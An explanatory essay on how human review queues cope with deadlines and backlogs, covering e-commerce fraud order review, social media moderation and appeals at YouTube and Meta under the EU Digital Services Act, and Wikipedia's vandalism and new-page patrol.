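A shop that holds an order for review faces two time limits. The first comes from the card authorisation, which only reserves the customer's money. The shop normally collects the money when it ships the goods, but the reservation lapses after a period that depends on the card network, often about a week, and the bank may refuse a new one. The second is the delivery deadline, which usually comes much sooner. If a customer orders at six in the evening for next-day delivery and the last van leaves at nine, reviewers have three hours.

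Buyers of digital goods expect them within seconds, so a shop that wants a person to check the order first has to make the customer wait. After delivery, the shop can still disable a software licence or a game account, but a thief may already have spent a gift card.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a fraudulent order costs a shop $200 and a review costs $3. Reviewers catch 70% of fraudulent orders, but they also cancel 5% of good ones, and each of those costs the shop $40 in lost profit and goodwill. If p is the chance that an order is fraudulent, reviewing it prevents an average loss of 0.7 × $200 × p. The review costs $3 plus an average of 0.05 × $40 × (1 − p) for good orders cancelled by mistake. The two sides are equal when

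> 140p = 3 + 2(1 − p), which gives p = 5/142 ≈ 3.5%

When the chance of fraud is below 3.5%, shipping the order without review costs the shop less than reviewing it. When fraud is likely enough, canceling the order without review is the cheapest choice. The table shows the average cost per order of each choice.

| Chance of fraud | Ship unread | Cancel unread | Review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | $4.00 | $39.20 | $6.16 |
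| 5% | $10.00 | $38.00 | $7.90 |
| 15% | $30.00 | $34.00 | $13.70 |
| 25% | $50.00 | $30.00 | $19.50 |
| 50% | $100.00 | $20.00 | $34.00 |

Review is the cheapest choice when the chance of fraud is between 3.5% and about 36%. These limits depend heavily on what the shop sells. A company that sells its own software loses little when a thief downloads a copy. If a fraudulent order costs it only $20 in fees, review costs more than it saves until the chance of fraud reaches 31%.

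The costs of mistakes are also harder to estimate than the cost of a review. If a customer whose order is wrongly cancelled never comes back, and the shop loses $200 instead of $40, the break-even point rises from 3.5% to 8.7%. Reviewers also may not catch 70% of the fraud in every queue. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* reports that Microsoft's reviewers found fraud harder to detect when they received fewer fraudulent orders, which fits the research on rare targets in baggage screening. If reviewers caught only 40% of the fraud among low-scoring orders, the break-even point for reviewing those orders would be 6.1%.

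### When the van is about to leave

If nobody has reviewed an order by its deadline, the shop has to ship it, cancel it or deliver late. If shipping a fraudulent order loses $200 and cancelling a legitimate one loses $40, the shop loses less on average by shipping unreviewed orders with a chance of fraud below 16.7% and cancelling those above it. Applying a single rule to the whole backlog can be expensive. If the shop cancels 1,000 unreviewed orders with a 5% chance of fraud each, it loses about $38,000, while shipping them would lose about $10,000.

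The default also determines who is harmed by the backlog. If the shop ships, it bears most of the loss, though some cardholders have to dispute a payment they never made. If it cancels, 950 honest customers don't get what they ordered. The $40 in the calculation covers only the shop's cost for each of these cancellations, so a shop that ignores the harm to customers will cancel too readily.

When reviewers can't check every order, they should start with those where a review saves the most money compared with the better of shipping or cancelling unread. A review saves $2.10 over shipping unread when the chance of fraud is 5%, and $16.30 when it is 15%. At 25%, it saves $10.50 over cancelling unread. A reviewer who always takes the highest fraud score first would begin with orders that the shop should cancel without review.

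The choice of default matters most during holidays. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *2017 True Cost of Fraud Study* (2017) found that fraud attempts peak in holiday periods, so the share of orders worth checking may rise along with the number of orders. Delaying orders for review is also less useful then, since a present that arrives after Christmas may be no better than a cancelled one.

Suppose a team can review 1,000 orders a day and the software holds 3,000 a day in December, each with a 5% chance of fraud. Shipping the other 2,000 without review costs the shop $4,200 a day more than reviewing them would, and cancelling them costs $60,200 more. The shop could pay temporary reviewers up to $5.10 an order instead of $3, if they were as accurate as the regular staff. Above that price, shipping the orders without review would cost less.

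### What shops report

The newest figures come from the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* by the Merchant Risk Council, an association for people who work on payments and fraud. The Council surveyed 1,278 of them in 37 countries in November and December 2025. Visa Acceptance Solutions and Verifi, both part of Visa, sponsored the survey. They sell fraud screening and dispute services, so they benefit if shops replace reviewers with software.

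On average, people reviewed 21% of a shop's orders and rejected 18% of those. Multiplying the two averages suggests that reviewers rejected roughly 3.8% of all orders. The average shop rejected 5.2% of its orders on suspicion of fraud, so people probably made most of those rejections.

Just over half (52%) of the senior fraud staff surveyed expect spending on people to stay flat or fall over the next two years. The share of respondents whose top priority is cutting costs has risen from 10% in 2024 to 29%. The published survey results don't cover how many held orders pass their deadline unreviewed, so they can't show whether these teams keep up.

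Online shops have long wanted to do less manual review. In 2015, North American retailers spent 46% of their fraud budgets on order review staff, according to Chain Store Age's *Survey* (2016). Cybersource's *2021 Global Fraud Report* (2021) found that review-related costs took 36% of fraud spending worldwide and that 65% of shops planned to reduce or end manual review. That share was 60% in Cybersource's *Global fraud and payments report 2022* (2022) and 63% in the next year's survey, by Visa Acceptance Solutions (2023). The table adds North American figures from CyberSource's *Online Fraud Benchmark Report* (2017).

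| Report year | Orders reviewed by people | Reviewed orders declined | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2016, North America | 29% | – | Chain Store Age |
| 2017, North America | 25% | 11% | CyberSource |
| 2019 | 25% | 12% | Cybersource |
| 2021 | 20% | 17% | Cybersource |
| 2022 | 18% | 12% | Cybersource |
| 2023 | 19% | 15% | Visa Acceptance Solutions |
| 2024 | 25% | – | Merchant Risk Council |
| 2025 | 23% | 19% | Merchant Risk Council |
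| 2026 | 21% | 18% | Merchant Risk Council |

The Merchant Risk Council describes the fall in manual review from 25% to 21% since 2024 as a slow but significant decline. The trend is much less clear over a longer period. Most shops surveyed in 2021 wanted to cut back on manual review, but the average reported five years later was slightly higher.

The figures are respondents' own estimates, and the sample changes from year to year. Asia-Pacific shops declined 23% of the orders they reviewed in 2021, up 16 percentage points, but only 12% in 2022. Differences between the samples seem at least as likely to explain these swings as changes in reviewers' habits.

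The averages also count every shop equally, whatever its size. In the 2017 report, businesses with less than $5 million in online revenue reviewed 47% of their orders, while those with more than $100 million reviewed 8%. Size made little difference in 2026, but the Council's own members, most of them large, reviewed only 8%. The share of all online orders that a person reviews could therefore be well below 21%.

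Those members reported that 0.3% of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent, compared with 4.0% at other large companies, which had people review 22% of orders. Software screened 83% of the members' orders and 52% of the other companies'. This suggests that a shop can keep fraud low without reviewing a fifth of its orders. But only about 60 members answered the questions on fraud, and they more often sell digital goods, so other shops might not get the same results by copying them.

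A high acceptance rate among reviewed orders doesn't by itself show that people are reviewing too many. CyberSource, which sells automatic screening, took the 89% rate in its 2017 report as an indicator that they were reviewing more orders than might be necessary. But in the worked example, reviewers would approve 93% of orders exactly at the break-even point, so a queue from which they approve 89% could consist entirely of orders worth checking.

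Some shops now also have to judge orders placed by AI agents on a customer's behalf. In the 2026 survey, 19% had a plan and the systems to accept such payments. These agents lack human cues such as hesitation, which makes fraud harder to detect, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Payments Fraud Evolves into More Frequent, Lower-Value Digital Transactions* (2026). Reviewers who rely on a customer's behavior on the website would lose some of their evidence. Neither source measures how well people judge these orders. Crowdfund Insider reports that 58% of businesses face rising review costs but doesn't attribute the rise to AI agents.

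### Good customers who never complain

A reviewer who approves a fraudulent order will probably cause a chargeback. If she cancels a good one, the customer has no payment to dispute and may buy from another shop. Suppose reviewers with the error rates in the worked example check 1,000 orders, 50 of them fraudulent. They cancel 35 of the fraudulent orders and about 48 of the 950 good ones. More than half of their cancellations are therefore mistakes, but the shop will hear about only the 15 fraudulent orders they approved.

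A manager who judges reviewers by chargebacks will push them to refuse more orders. Suppose they then catch 80% of the fraud but cancel 15% of the good orders. Chargebacks fall from 15 to 10, which saves $1,000, but wrong cancellations rise from about 48 to 143, which costs $3,800. The shop is $2,800 worse off, even though the manager sees fewer mistakes.

*Discriminative Data-driven Self-adaptive Fraud Control Decision System with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a 14-week test at Microsoft of three experimental systems that adjusted to the reviewers' accuracy. Reviewers rejected too many good transactions, so the systems began sending them fewer transactions. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* reports that reviewers also tend to become stricter after a rise in reported fraud.

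Chargebacks arrive too late to correct much. If thieves find a new trick in late November, the shop may not see the disputes until January, after reviewers have approved a season of similar orders. Reviewers' decisions are available within minutes or hours, but *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) warns that they may be unreliable. If a shop trains its scoring software on those decisions without waiting for chargebacks, the software may repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

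Some chargebacks are also misleading evidence of reviewer error. Shops in the 2026 survey attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to customers who had received their goods and disputed the payment anyway. A reviewer who approved one of those orders had correctly recognised a real customer.

Many shops haven't used even the feedback they get. The Fraud Practice, a consultancy, noted that only two-thirds of the North American merchants in one CyberSource survey tracked fraud among the orders they had reviewed. The others couldn't tell how often their reviewers had approved a fraudulent order.

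Estimates of wrongly refused orders are even weaker. Digital Commerce 360 reports that in 2015, 70% of the shops that tracked these mistakes believed that up to 10% of the orders they rejected were genuine. In the 2026 survey, 44% of large companies outside the Council put their false-positive rate above 5%, but the same group rejected only 5.2% of its orders on average. If the false-positive rate were also a share of all orders, nearly every rejection at many of these companies would be a mistake. The survey question didn't specify whether the rate was a share of all orders or of rejected orders, and some respondents presumably gave a share of rejected orders.

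A shop could measure how often its reviewers cancel good orders by shipping a random sample of the orders they wanted to cancel and waiting for chargebacks. In the example, about 42 of every 100 such orders would be fraudulent and cost $8,400, while the 58 good ones would save $2,320. The test would therefore cost about $6,100 per 100 orders, or less if the shop sampled only cheap orders.

Customer complaints cost less to collect. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* suggests using customer service's final decisions to evaluate the system. If a customer calls about a cancelled order and proves that the card is hers, the shop learns of one mistake and may still send the goods. But the shop can't estimate its error rate from complaints alone, because it doesn't know how many customers with wrongly cancelled orders never called.

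## Content moderation and appeals

Social media companies learn of many moderation mistakes only when somebody complains. They publish posts without checking them first, use software to remove many that seem to break the rules, and leave people to correct the errors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, notes that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

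### Harmful posts left up, acceptable posts taken down

A platform's reviewers have two queues. One contains live posts that users have reported or software has flagged for possible removal. The other contains appeals from people who want a removed post restored.

A platform that lets software remove any post that is more likely than not to break the rules takes harmful posts down quickly, but it also removes many acceptable ones. Requiring near-certainty reduces wrong removals but leaves more harmful posts up until a person reviews them. A platform short of reviewers therefore has to choose which kind of mistake to make more often. In 2020 the two largest platforms faced this choice at the same time and decided differently.

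### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of Covid-19. Until then, software had flagged suspicious videos and passed many of them to reviewers, who found each quarter that millions did not break the rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers, the company let the software remove more videos by itself rather than remove only those that people had time to check. It accepted lower accuracy as a result, particularly for violent extremism and child safety.

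The table combines figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) with exact appeal counts from MyJoyOnline. The percentages are calculated from these numbers.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Removals that led to an appeal | 2.7% | 2.9% |
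| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |
| Removals reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The additional removals seem to have been much less accurate than the usual ones. If YouTube's usual 6.1 million removals drew as many appeals as before, with the same results, the additional 5.3 million drew about 160,000 appeals, of which 120,000 (75%) succeeded.

This was not a controlled experiment, and the kinds of video removed also changed, with child safety overtaking spam as the main reason for removal. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos it removed without human review. Creators then had less reason to appeal, so more of them may have accepted a wrong removal.

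Facebook also sent many moderators home, but it removed less content. According to Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half and removals of suicide-related posts by 79%. Users are unlikely to have posted that much less of this material, so more of it probably stayed up.

YouTube soon changed its arrangement. Tubefilter (2020) reported that Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, said in September that it was bringing back more human reviewers.

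### Cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme was meant to prevent wrong removals by having people review certain posts again before the company took them down. Posts by listed users, such as politicians, celebrities and business partners, stayed up until this extra review ended. A post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it, even if every reviewer found that it broke the rules.

In 2022 the Oversight Board found that decisions on these posts took more than five days on average. Posts from the United States averaged about 12 days and those from Afghanistan and Syria about 17, and one post waited 222 days. Meta's target for the first extra review was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. Meta told the Board that it had never intended to run a constant backlog and that the waiting posts were probably of low severity.

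Human review did not keep pace in at least one case. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted a video containing intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

The delay did protect some acceptable posts. Reviewers decided that between 30% and 90% of the posts they examined from listed accounts broke no rule, depending on the period. The other 10% to 70% broke a rule but had stayed up for days because they came from listed accounts.

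A second part of cross-check covered everyone else. An algorithm picked out posts that Meta was about to remove or otherwise penalize, but where a mistake seemed likely or serious, and put them in a queue for human review. These posts also stayed up while they waited, but only for two to four days. If nobody had reviewed a post by then, Meta went ahead with the removal or other penalty.

Reviewers overturned 70% to 80% of the decisions they got to in this queue, so most of the posts that expired before review were probably acceptable too. The rate may have been lower for those posts, since the algorithm put the most likely mistakes first. If it was 70%, removing 1,000 expired posts meant taking down 700 acceptable ones and 300 that broke the rules. This makes sense only if leaving up a bad post does more than 2.3 times as much harm as removing a good one.

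The Board asked Meta to clear its backlogs without sending fewer posts for review, the method US Bank used to keep its queue of alerts short. Meta agreed and promised time limits for reviews, but it refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained while they waited. Meta said it had avoided a backlog in the second queue largely by letting the earlier decision stand after a certain time, which empties the queue without anyone reviewing more posts. It said it would consider doing the same for listed accounts when volumes surged.

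By mid-2023 Meta had cleared the backlog for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of cases, the time to a decision was 96% shorter than in the second half of 2022. That would cut a five-day wait to about five hours. The figure excludes the other 10% of cases, and the Board doesn't separate faster reviews from decisions that took effect because time ran out.

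### Most views come early

Five hours and five days differ so much because, as Meta told the Board, "most views happen when content is fresh." The effect of a delay can be estimated with a half-life, the time in which a post receives half of the views it has still to come. If the half-life is h and a moderator removes the post after time t,

> Share of views prevented = 2^(−t/h)

The half-lives in the table are invented. The first might suit a post in a fast-moving feed, and the second a video that people also find through search.

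| Post removed after | Views prevented, half-life 12 hours | Views prevented, half-life 3 days |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 94% | 99% |
| 1 day | 25% | 79% |
| 5 days | 0.1% | 31% |
| 12 days | Almost none | 6% |

With the shorter half-life, removing a post after cross-check's average delay would have prevented one view in a thousand. Removal also doesn't delete copies, and the Board notes that people inevitably record and reshare posts from accounts with large followings.

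Restoring a post late can be futile. If a post announcing a Saturday protest is removed on Thursday and restored on Monday, it can no longer bring people to the protest. Even a post that isn't tied to a date may get little attention unless the platform shows it to people as if it were new. Late restoration is more useful for accounts, because someone who gets back 20 years of photos and contacts after a month has recovered most of what she lost.

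Between late 2017 and the end of 2019, YouTube removed 65% to 81% of offending videos each quarter before anyone had watched them, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. This is fast, but the figure counts every video equally, so a video with one view and a video with 56 million both count as seen. YouTube has published more detailed ranges since 2023, but the top range is 10,000 views or more, so even these can't show how much of the total audience saw a video before its removal.

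### Complaints in the European Union

Since February 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has given users of most online platforms a right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms must explain each decision, as heise online's *50 million times right* describes, and users have at least six months to complain.

By early 2026, users had challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Few of these disputes were about the law. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms.

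Reversal rates differ between platforms. Automattic, which runs the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,255 appeals from EU users and rejected 2,960, according to its *Report Appeals*. Excluding duplicates, that is a reversal rate of 52%. Tumblr might make more mistakes than other platforms, judge appeals more generously or receive fewer hopeless ones.

The law also requires platforms to report how they use automation and the median time they take to decide a complaint. The largest platforms must state how many moderators they have for each EU language. These numbers aren't enough to determine whether review keeps up. A platform could have a median of six hours even if 40% of complaints took more than a week. To calculate moderators' utilisation, one would also need to know how many posts they receive and how long each takes to review.

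Article 20 of the Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by automation alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. Software therefore can't reject an appeal against its own decision with nobody responsible for the result. But the article doesn't set a minimum review time or specify what the staff must examine. Cigna's doctors also signed every denial, but spent only 1.2 seconds on each. A platform that had a model draft its answers and a person approve them in batches might claim to comply, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that person had looked at the posts. Platforms that break the Act's rules risk fines of up to 6% of their global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

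The rule doesn't protect people elsewhere. In September 2026, Meta shut down the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news coverage, reports that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and told her she couldn't appeal again. She could reach only chatbots and never learned which rule her Facebook account had broken.

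EU users who lose a complaint can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases where it could see the content. Some of those disputes were about posts that a platform had refused to take down.

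If complaints arrived at an even rate, platforms rejected about 29 million in those six months of 2025, and the independent bodies reviewed roughly one in every 16,000 of those. The share reviewed for the three platforms is probably somewhat higher, because the 29 million includes other platforms' rejections.

### Who appeals

The reversal rates of 30%, 52% and 59% cover only decisions that somebody challenged, so they don't show how often platforms get decisions wrong overall. To challenge a removal, a person has to notice it, believe it was wrong, and care enough to complain. To reach an independent body, they usually have to lose that first complaint and then try again. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, which may be why the reversal rate is higher at independent bodies.

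Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal, and b the share of rightly removed posts whose owners appeal. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly,

> Share of appeals that succeed = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

A platform publishes the result but seldom knows e, a or b. In early 2020, people appealed 2.7% of YouTube's removals, and a quarter of those appeals succeeded. These figures are consistent with every row of this table.

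| Removals that were wrong | Wrongly removed videos appealed | Rightly removed videos appealed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

In the first row, YouTube makes few mistakes, and appeals correct two-thirds of them. In the last row, it makes 25 times as many mistakes, and appeals correct one in 37. The first two rows seem more plausible than the last, since a spammer who has lost a thousand videos has little reason to appeal, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine which row is right.

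A change in who appeals can also look like a change in accuracy. In a more recent quarter, users appealed 482,453 of 9.5 million removals and YouTube reinstated 72,301 videos, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The share of removals appealed had risen to 5.1%, while only 15% of appeals succeeded. YouTube may have become more accurate since 2020, or people with weaker cases may have started to appeal. The 2020 jump in successful appeals is better evidence of a real change in accuracy, because the share of removals appealed had barely changed.

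Appeals provide even less information about harmful posts left up. The person with most reason to object may never see the post, and someone who reports it has less at stake than someone who has lost an account. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals by people who had reported a post, but 144 of those appeals didn't concern an earlier decision. One of the other nine succeeded. Tumblr's users had filed thousands of appeals about their own posts and accounts in an earlier six-month period.

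Cross-check's second queue found wrong removals without waiting for a complaint. Its algorithm chose posts by how likely and how serious a mistake was, and reviewers overturned most of the decisions they reviewed, a higher rate than in YouTube's appeals even in 2020. In an appeal, though, the owner may be able to explain what the post meant, which an algorithm or a hurried reviewer can easily miss.

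### Meta removes less, then automates more

In January 2025, Meta limited its automatic searches mainly to illegal material and severe violations, and said it would generally wait for a user report before acting on lesser ones. By the summer it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reported that the worldwide reduction had passed 90% by the third quarter.

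A platform that removes less will make fewer wrong removals even if its judgement doesn't improve. If it cuts removals from 100 million to 10 million and 10% are wrong in both cases, wrong removals fall from 10 million to 1 million. Social Media Today called Meta's summary misleading for a similar reason, pointing out that the company was taking less action against hateful content and dangerous organisations.

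Meta's estimates of how often people see harmful posts are more favourable. They were steady in most categories at the end of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Violent and graphic posts fell from about 0.2% of views on Facebook to about 0.15%, while nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the rise to new training for the reviewers who label its samples. The estimates don't suggest a general surge in harmful posts, though an average over all views could hide a campaign against a small group.

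Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, but this total includes hundreds of billions of posts each quarter, most of which nobody would think of removing. For someone whose post was removed, the relevant figure is the share of removals that were wrong. In the third quarter of 2025, this was just under 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram, or roughly 36.5 million and 16.2 million wrong removals. Unlike a reversal rate, these shares cover all removals, including those nobody appealed.

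In 2026 Meta began to hand more moderation to newer AI systems. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff. The employees also said that the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta responded that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because even if each decision is 13% less likely to be wrong, the total number of mistakes rises once the systems make over 15% more decisions, and fewer people are left to hear the appeals.

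That autumn, Meta restricted the Brazilian president Lula's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida, and each time blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). A campaign can call a reporter, and it needs its page back before people vote. In July, Constantin (2026) found in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users without such connections often can't appeal a wrongful ban except through more AI.

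## Wikipedia's checks on live edits and new pages

Anyone who thinks a Wikipedia edit is wrong can undo it, whereas someone who loses a post on social media has to persuade the platform to restore it. Wikipedia publishes nearly all changes immediately, keeps every earlier version of each page and shows which account made each change. Restoring an old version takes a few clicks, and there is no time limit. These features should make Wikipedia one of the easiest places for review after the fact to work well.

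### From filters to readers

Before Wikipedia saves an edit, software called the edit filter compares it with a list of conditions that volunteers maintain. The filter can refuse the edit, warn its author, or mark it for others to examine. All other checks happen after the edit is live.

ClueBot NG, a bot that has run since 2010, uses a neural network to look for vandalism and reverts what it finds without human approval. People can undo its reverts, and according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, an administrator can stop the bot by changing one page to "False." The German technology project reframetech points out that bots catch only the most obvious cases because they don't understand an article's context and can't check what is behind a link.

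Volunteers look for the rest. Some work through recent edits that software has ranked by how likely they are to be harmful. Others, who often know the subject well, keep watchlists that show them every change to the pages they care about. If these volunteers miss a mistake, Wikipedia depends on readers who happen to notice it.

### Four weeks without the bot, or several

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG broke down four times, each time for a few days to a few weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these breakdowns as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks* and found that bad edits took almost twice as long to revert while the bot was down. A smaller share of the edits from those periods was reverted at first, but volunteers and other tools eventually reverted the remaining bad ones.

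The bot therefore made the clean-up faster but not more complete. Faster clean-up still means that fewer readers see the vandalism. If 60 people an hour read a page, removing vandalism after ten minutes instead of 20 means that ten people see it instead of 20.

The study is good evidence that the layers can compensate for each other, but only for vandalism that somebody recognised, because an edit that looked fine to everyone wouldn't count as a late revert. The breakdowns were also short, and volunteers who put in extra hours for two weeks might not keep doing so for years. They may also have less time to spare now. New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025 while edits rose by 37%, according to The Signpost (2026), the volunteers' newspaper. Registrations are only a rough guide to review capacity, though, since most people who open an account never review anything.

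Reverting edits quickly may itself have reduced the number of volunteers. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) lists Wikipedia's restrictive quality control, and the software that rejects contributions, among the key causes of newcomers leaving. A wrong revert is easy to undo, but the newcomer whose work was removed may not stay to undo it, and some of those who left would have become reviewers.

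### Why some hoaxes last for years

Most vandalism disappears quickly, but a few hoaxes have survived for years. An article about the "Bicholim conflict," a war in 17th-century India that never took place, stayed up from 2007 until the end of 2012. "Jar'Edo Wens," a made-up Aboriginal god, lasted almost ten years.

A simple model explains how both can be true. Suppose each reader of a false statement has a 1% chance of recognising it and removing it. Then

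> P(removed after n readers) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Half of such errors are gone after 69 readers, and 95% after about 300. How long that takes depends on the page.

| Readers a day | Half of errors removed within | 95% removed within |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1.7 hours | 7 hours |
| 10 | 7 days | 30 days |
| 1 | 69 days | 10 months |

An error on any of these pages misleads about 100 people on average. A falsehood that lasts ten months on an obscure page may therefore do no more harm than one that lasts an afternoon on a popular page. Errors that are harder to recognise mislead more people. If only one reader in 10,000 recognises a hoax, it misleads about 10,000 people on average, however busy the page is.

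The Bicholim article was long and cited books that didn't exist. A volunteer reviewed it and gave it Wikipedia's "good article" rating. More reviewers or a shorter queue wouldn't have helped unless a reviewer had looked for the books. When somebody finally did, editors could easily delete the article, but they couldn't correct what its readers had believed for five years.

### New articles that nobody is watching

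A new article starts with few readers and isn't on anyone's watchlist, so two of the usual checks hardly work. Wikipedia puts it in a separate queue, where volunteers in the new-page patrol check whether it is an advertisement, copies someone else's text or covers a subject too obscure for an encyclopedia. They then mark it as reviewed, tag its problems or propose deletion.

Readers can open a new article before a patroller has reviewed it, but for 90 days Wikipedia asks search engines not to list it unless a patroller has approved it. After that, search engines may list it even if nobody has looked at it.

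The backlog figures come from Kudpung's *NPR and AfC* (2018), a developers' discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator titled *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki*, and the New Pages Patrol newsletters found on the Wikipedia pages *New pages patrol/Newsletter* and *User talk:Alsee*.

| Date | Unreviewed articles |
|---|---:|
| Late 2016 | about 22,000 |
| About a year later | 3,500 |
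| June 2018 | 700 |
| Mid-2022 | 14,000 |
| October 2022, before a drive | 9,700 |
| October 2022, after it | 0 |
| October 2023, before a drive | 11,626 |
| October 2023, after it | 7,609 |
| January 2024, before a drive | 13,650 |

Two changes preceded the low point of 2018. In November 2016, Wikipedia began letting only users with a special reviewer right mark pages as patrolled. Before then, almost any user could do it, and many did it badly. In April 2018, after a six-month trial, Wikipedia stopped brand-new accounts from publishing articles directly. Kudpung reports that the number of totally inappropriate pages fell within minutes.

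Kudpung, who created the reviewer right, attributes most of the fall in the backlog to it. However, the trial overlapped with the same period, so the figures can't separate the two effects. Some of the work also moved to a separate queue for drafts, where new users now send their articles and other volunteers decide whether to publish them. Kudpung says this added less work than people had feared.

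### 750 reviewers, 100 of them active

By 2022 the backlog had returned. The Signpost (2022) reports that in July a patroller asked the trustees of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, what they were doing to protect the patrol from "system overload."

Participants in the Phabricator discussion disagreed about the cause. Kudpung argued that more people in non-English-speaking countries were now writing for the English edition, which had cancelled out the benefit of the 2018 limit. Kaldari, a developer, replied that the number of new articles a day had been falling for years. If he was right, the patrol had lost capacity, possibly because so few reviewers were active. By Kudpung's own count, about 750 people had the reviewer right, but only half of them had ever used it, and around 100 did a significant amount of patrolling.

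Little's law implies that reviewers need to deal with about 156 articles a day (14,000/90) for 14,000 waiting articles to have an average wait of 90 days. That is roughly one and a half articles a day for each of 100 active reviewers, or one every five days if all 750 took part. Both workloads seem small, but the reviewers are volunteers, and Kudpung had earlier described the work as the "mundane and depressing task of repetitively tagging trash."

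The patrollers asked for a longer deadline instead. They wanted Wikipedia to keep unreviewed articles out of search results indefinitely, since spammers write them largely to be found there. Several developers objected:

- Kaldari thought the prospect of waiting a year for an article to become truly live would discourage honest contributors as well as spammers. The worst pages, such as personal attacks, were typically gone within days anyway.
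- Another developer warned that search engines don't notice promptly when Wikipedia lifts the block. Google may treat a hidden page as missing and not return for months, while websites that copy Wikipedia appear in the results instead.
- A third preferred to spend developers' time on tools that would keep the backlog down.

The patrollers eventually gave up on the request, so the limit stayed at 90 days. Developers have proposed better signals to tell search engines when a page is ready, according to a later request on Wikimedia Phabricator.

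Kaldari also looked through the older pages in the queue and found that other editors had already tidied or tagged nearly all of them. Wikipedia's backlog may therefore understate how much people have examined, unlike the approval records at Bashi AI, which overstated it. But an editor who fixes an article's spelling hasn't necessarily checked whether its subject exists.

### Clearing the queue by campaign

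In October 2022, while the developers were still discussing the request, volunteers cut the number of waiting articles from 9,700 to zero in a backlog drive, a month in which patrollers compete for points. Near the end of the month, a participant in the Phabricator discussion counted 142 articles still waiting.

Eleven months later there were 11,626, an average increase of about 1,050 a month. After the October 2023 drive, the backlog grew by 6,000 in two months. Between drives, then, new pages arrived faster than reviewers cleared them (utilisation was above 1). In March 2024 one coordinator estimated that holding the backlog steady would take three or four drives a year, but that four would burn people out. The coordinators settled on three (*New pages patrol/Backlog drives/May 2024*, Wikipedia's New Pages Patrol talk page, 2024).

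Backlog drives can empty a queue, but it is less clear how carefully volunteers read during them, because they earn points for the number of pages they finish. Wikipedia's New Pages Patrol page advises volunteers to reduce the backlog by starting with the oldest pages. A late review is still useful on Wikipedia because the article stays online and will have more readers. Starting with the oldest cases would waste reviewers' time if they were checking refunds that nobody could cancel any more.

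In 2026 some pages were again waiting well past 90 days. Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026), an automatically generated list of science and technology articles, had 603 unreviewed entries on 25 March, including one created 200 days earlier. A month later, Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/Culture/Linguistics* (2026) had 62, including one created 299 days earlier. The total backlog was at least several hundred and probably much larger, because these lists cover only two subject areas. A page's age can overstate its wait, because the page may have spent months as a draft or a redirect before it joined the queue.

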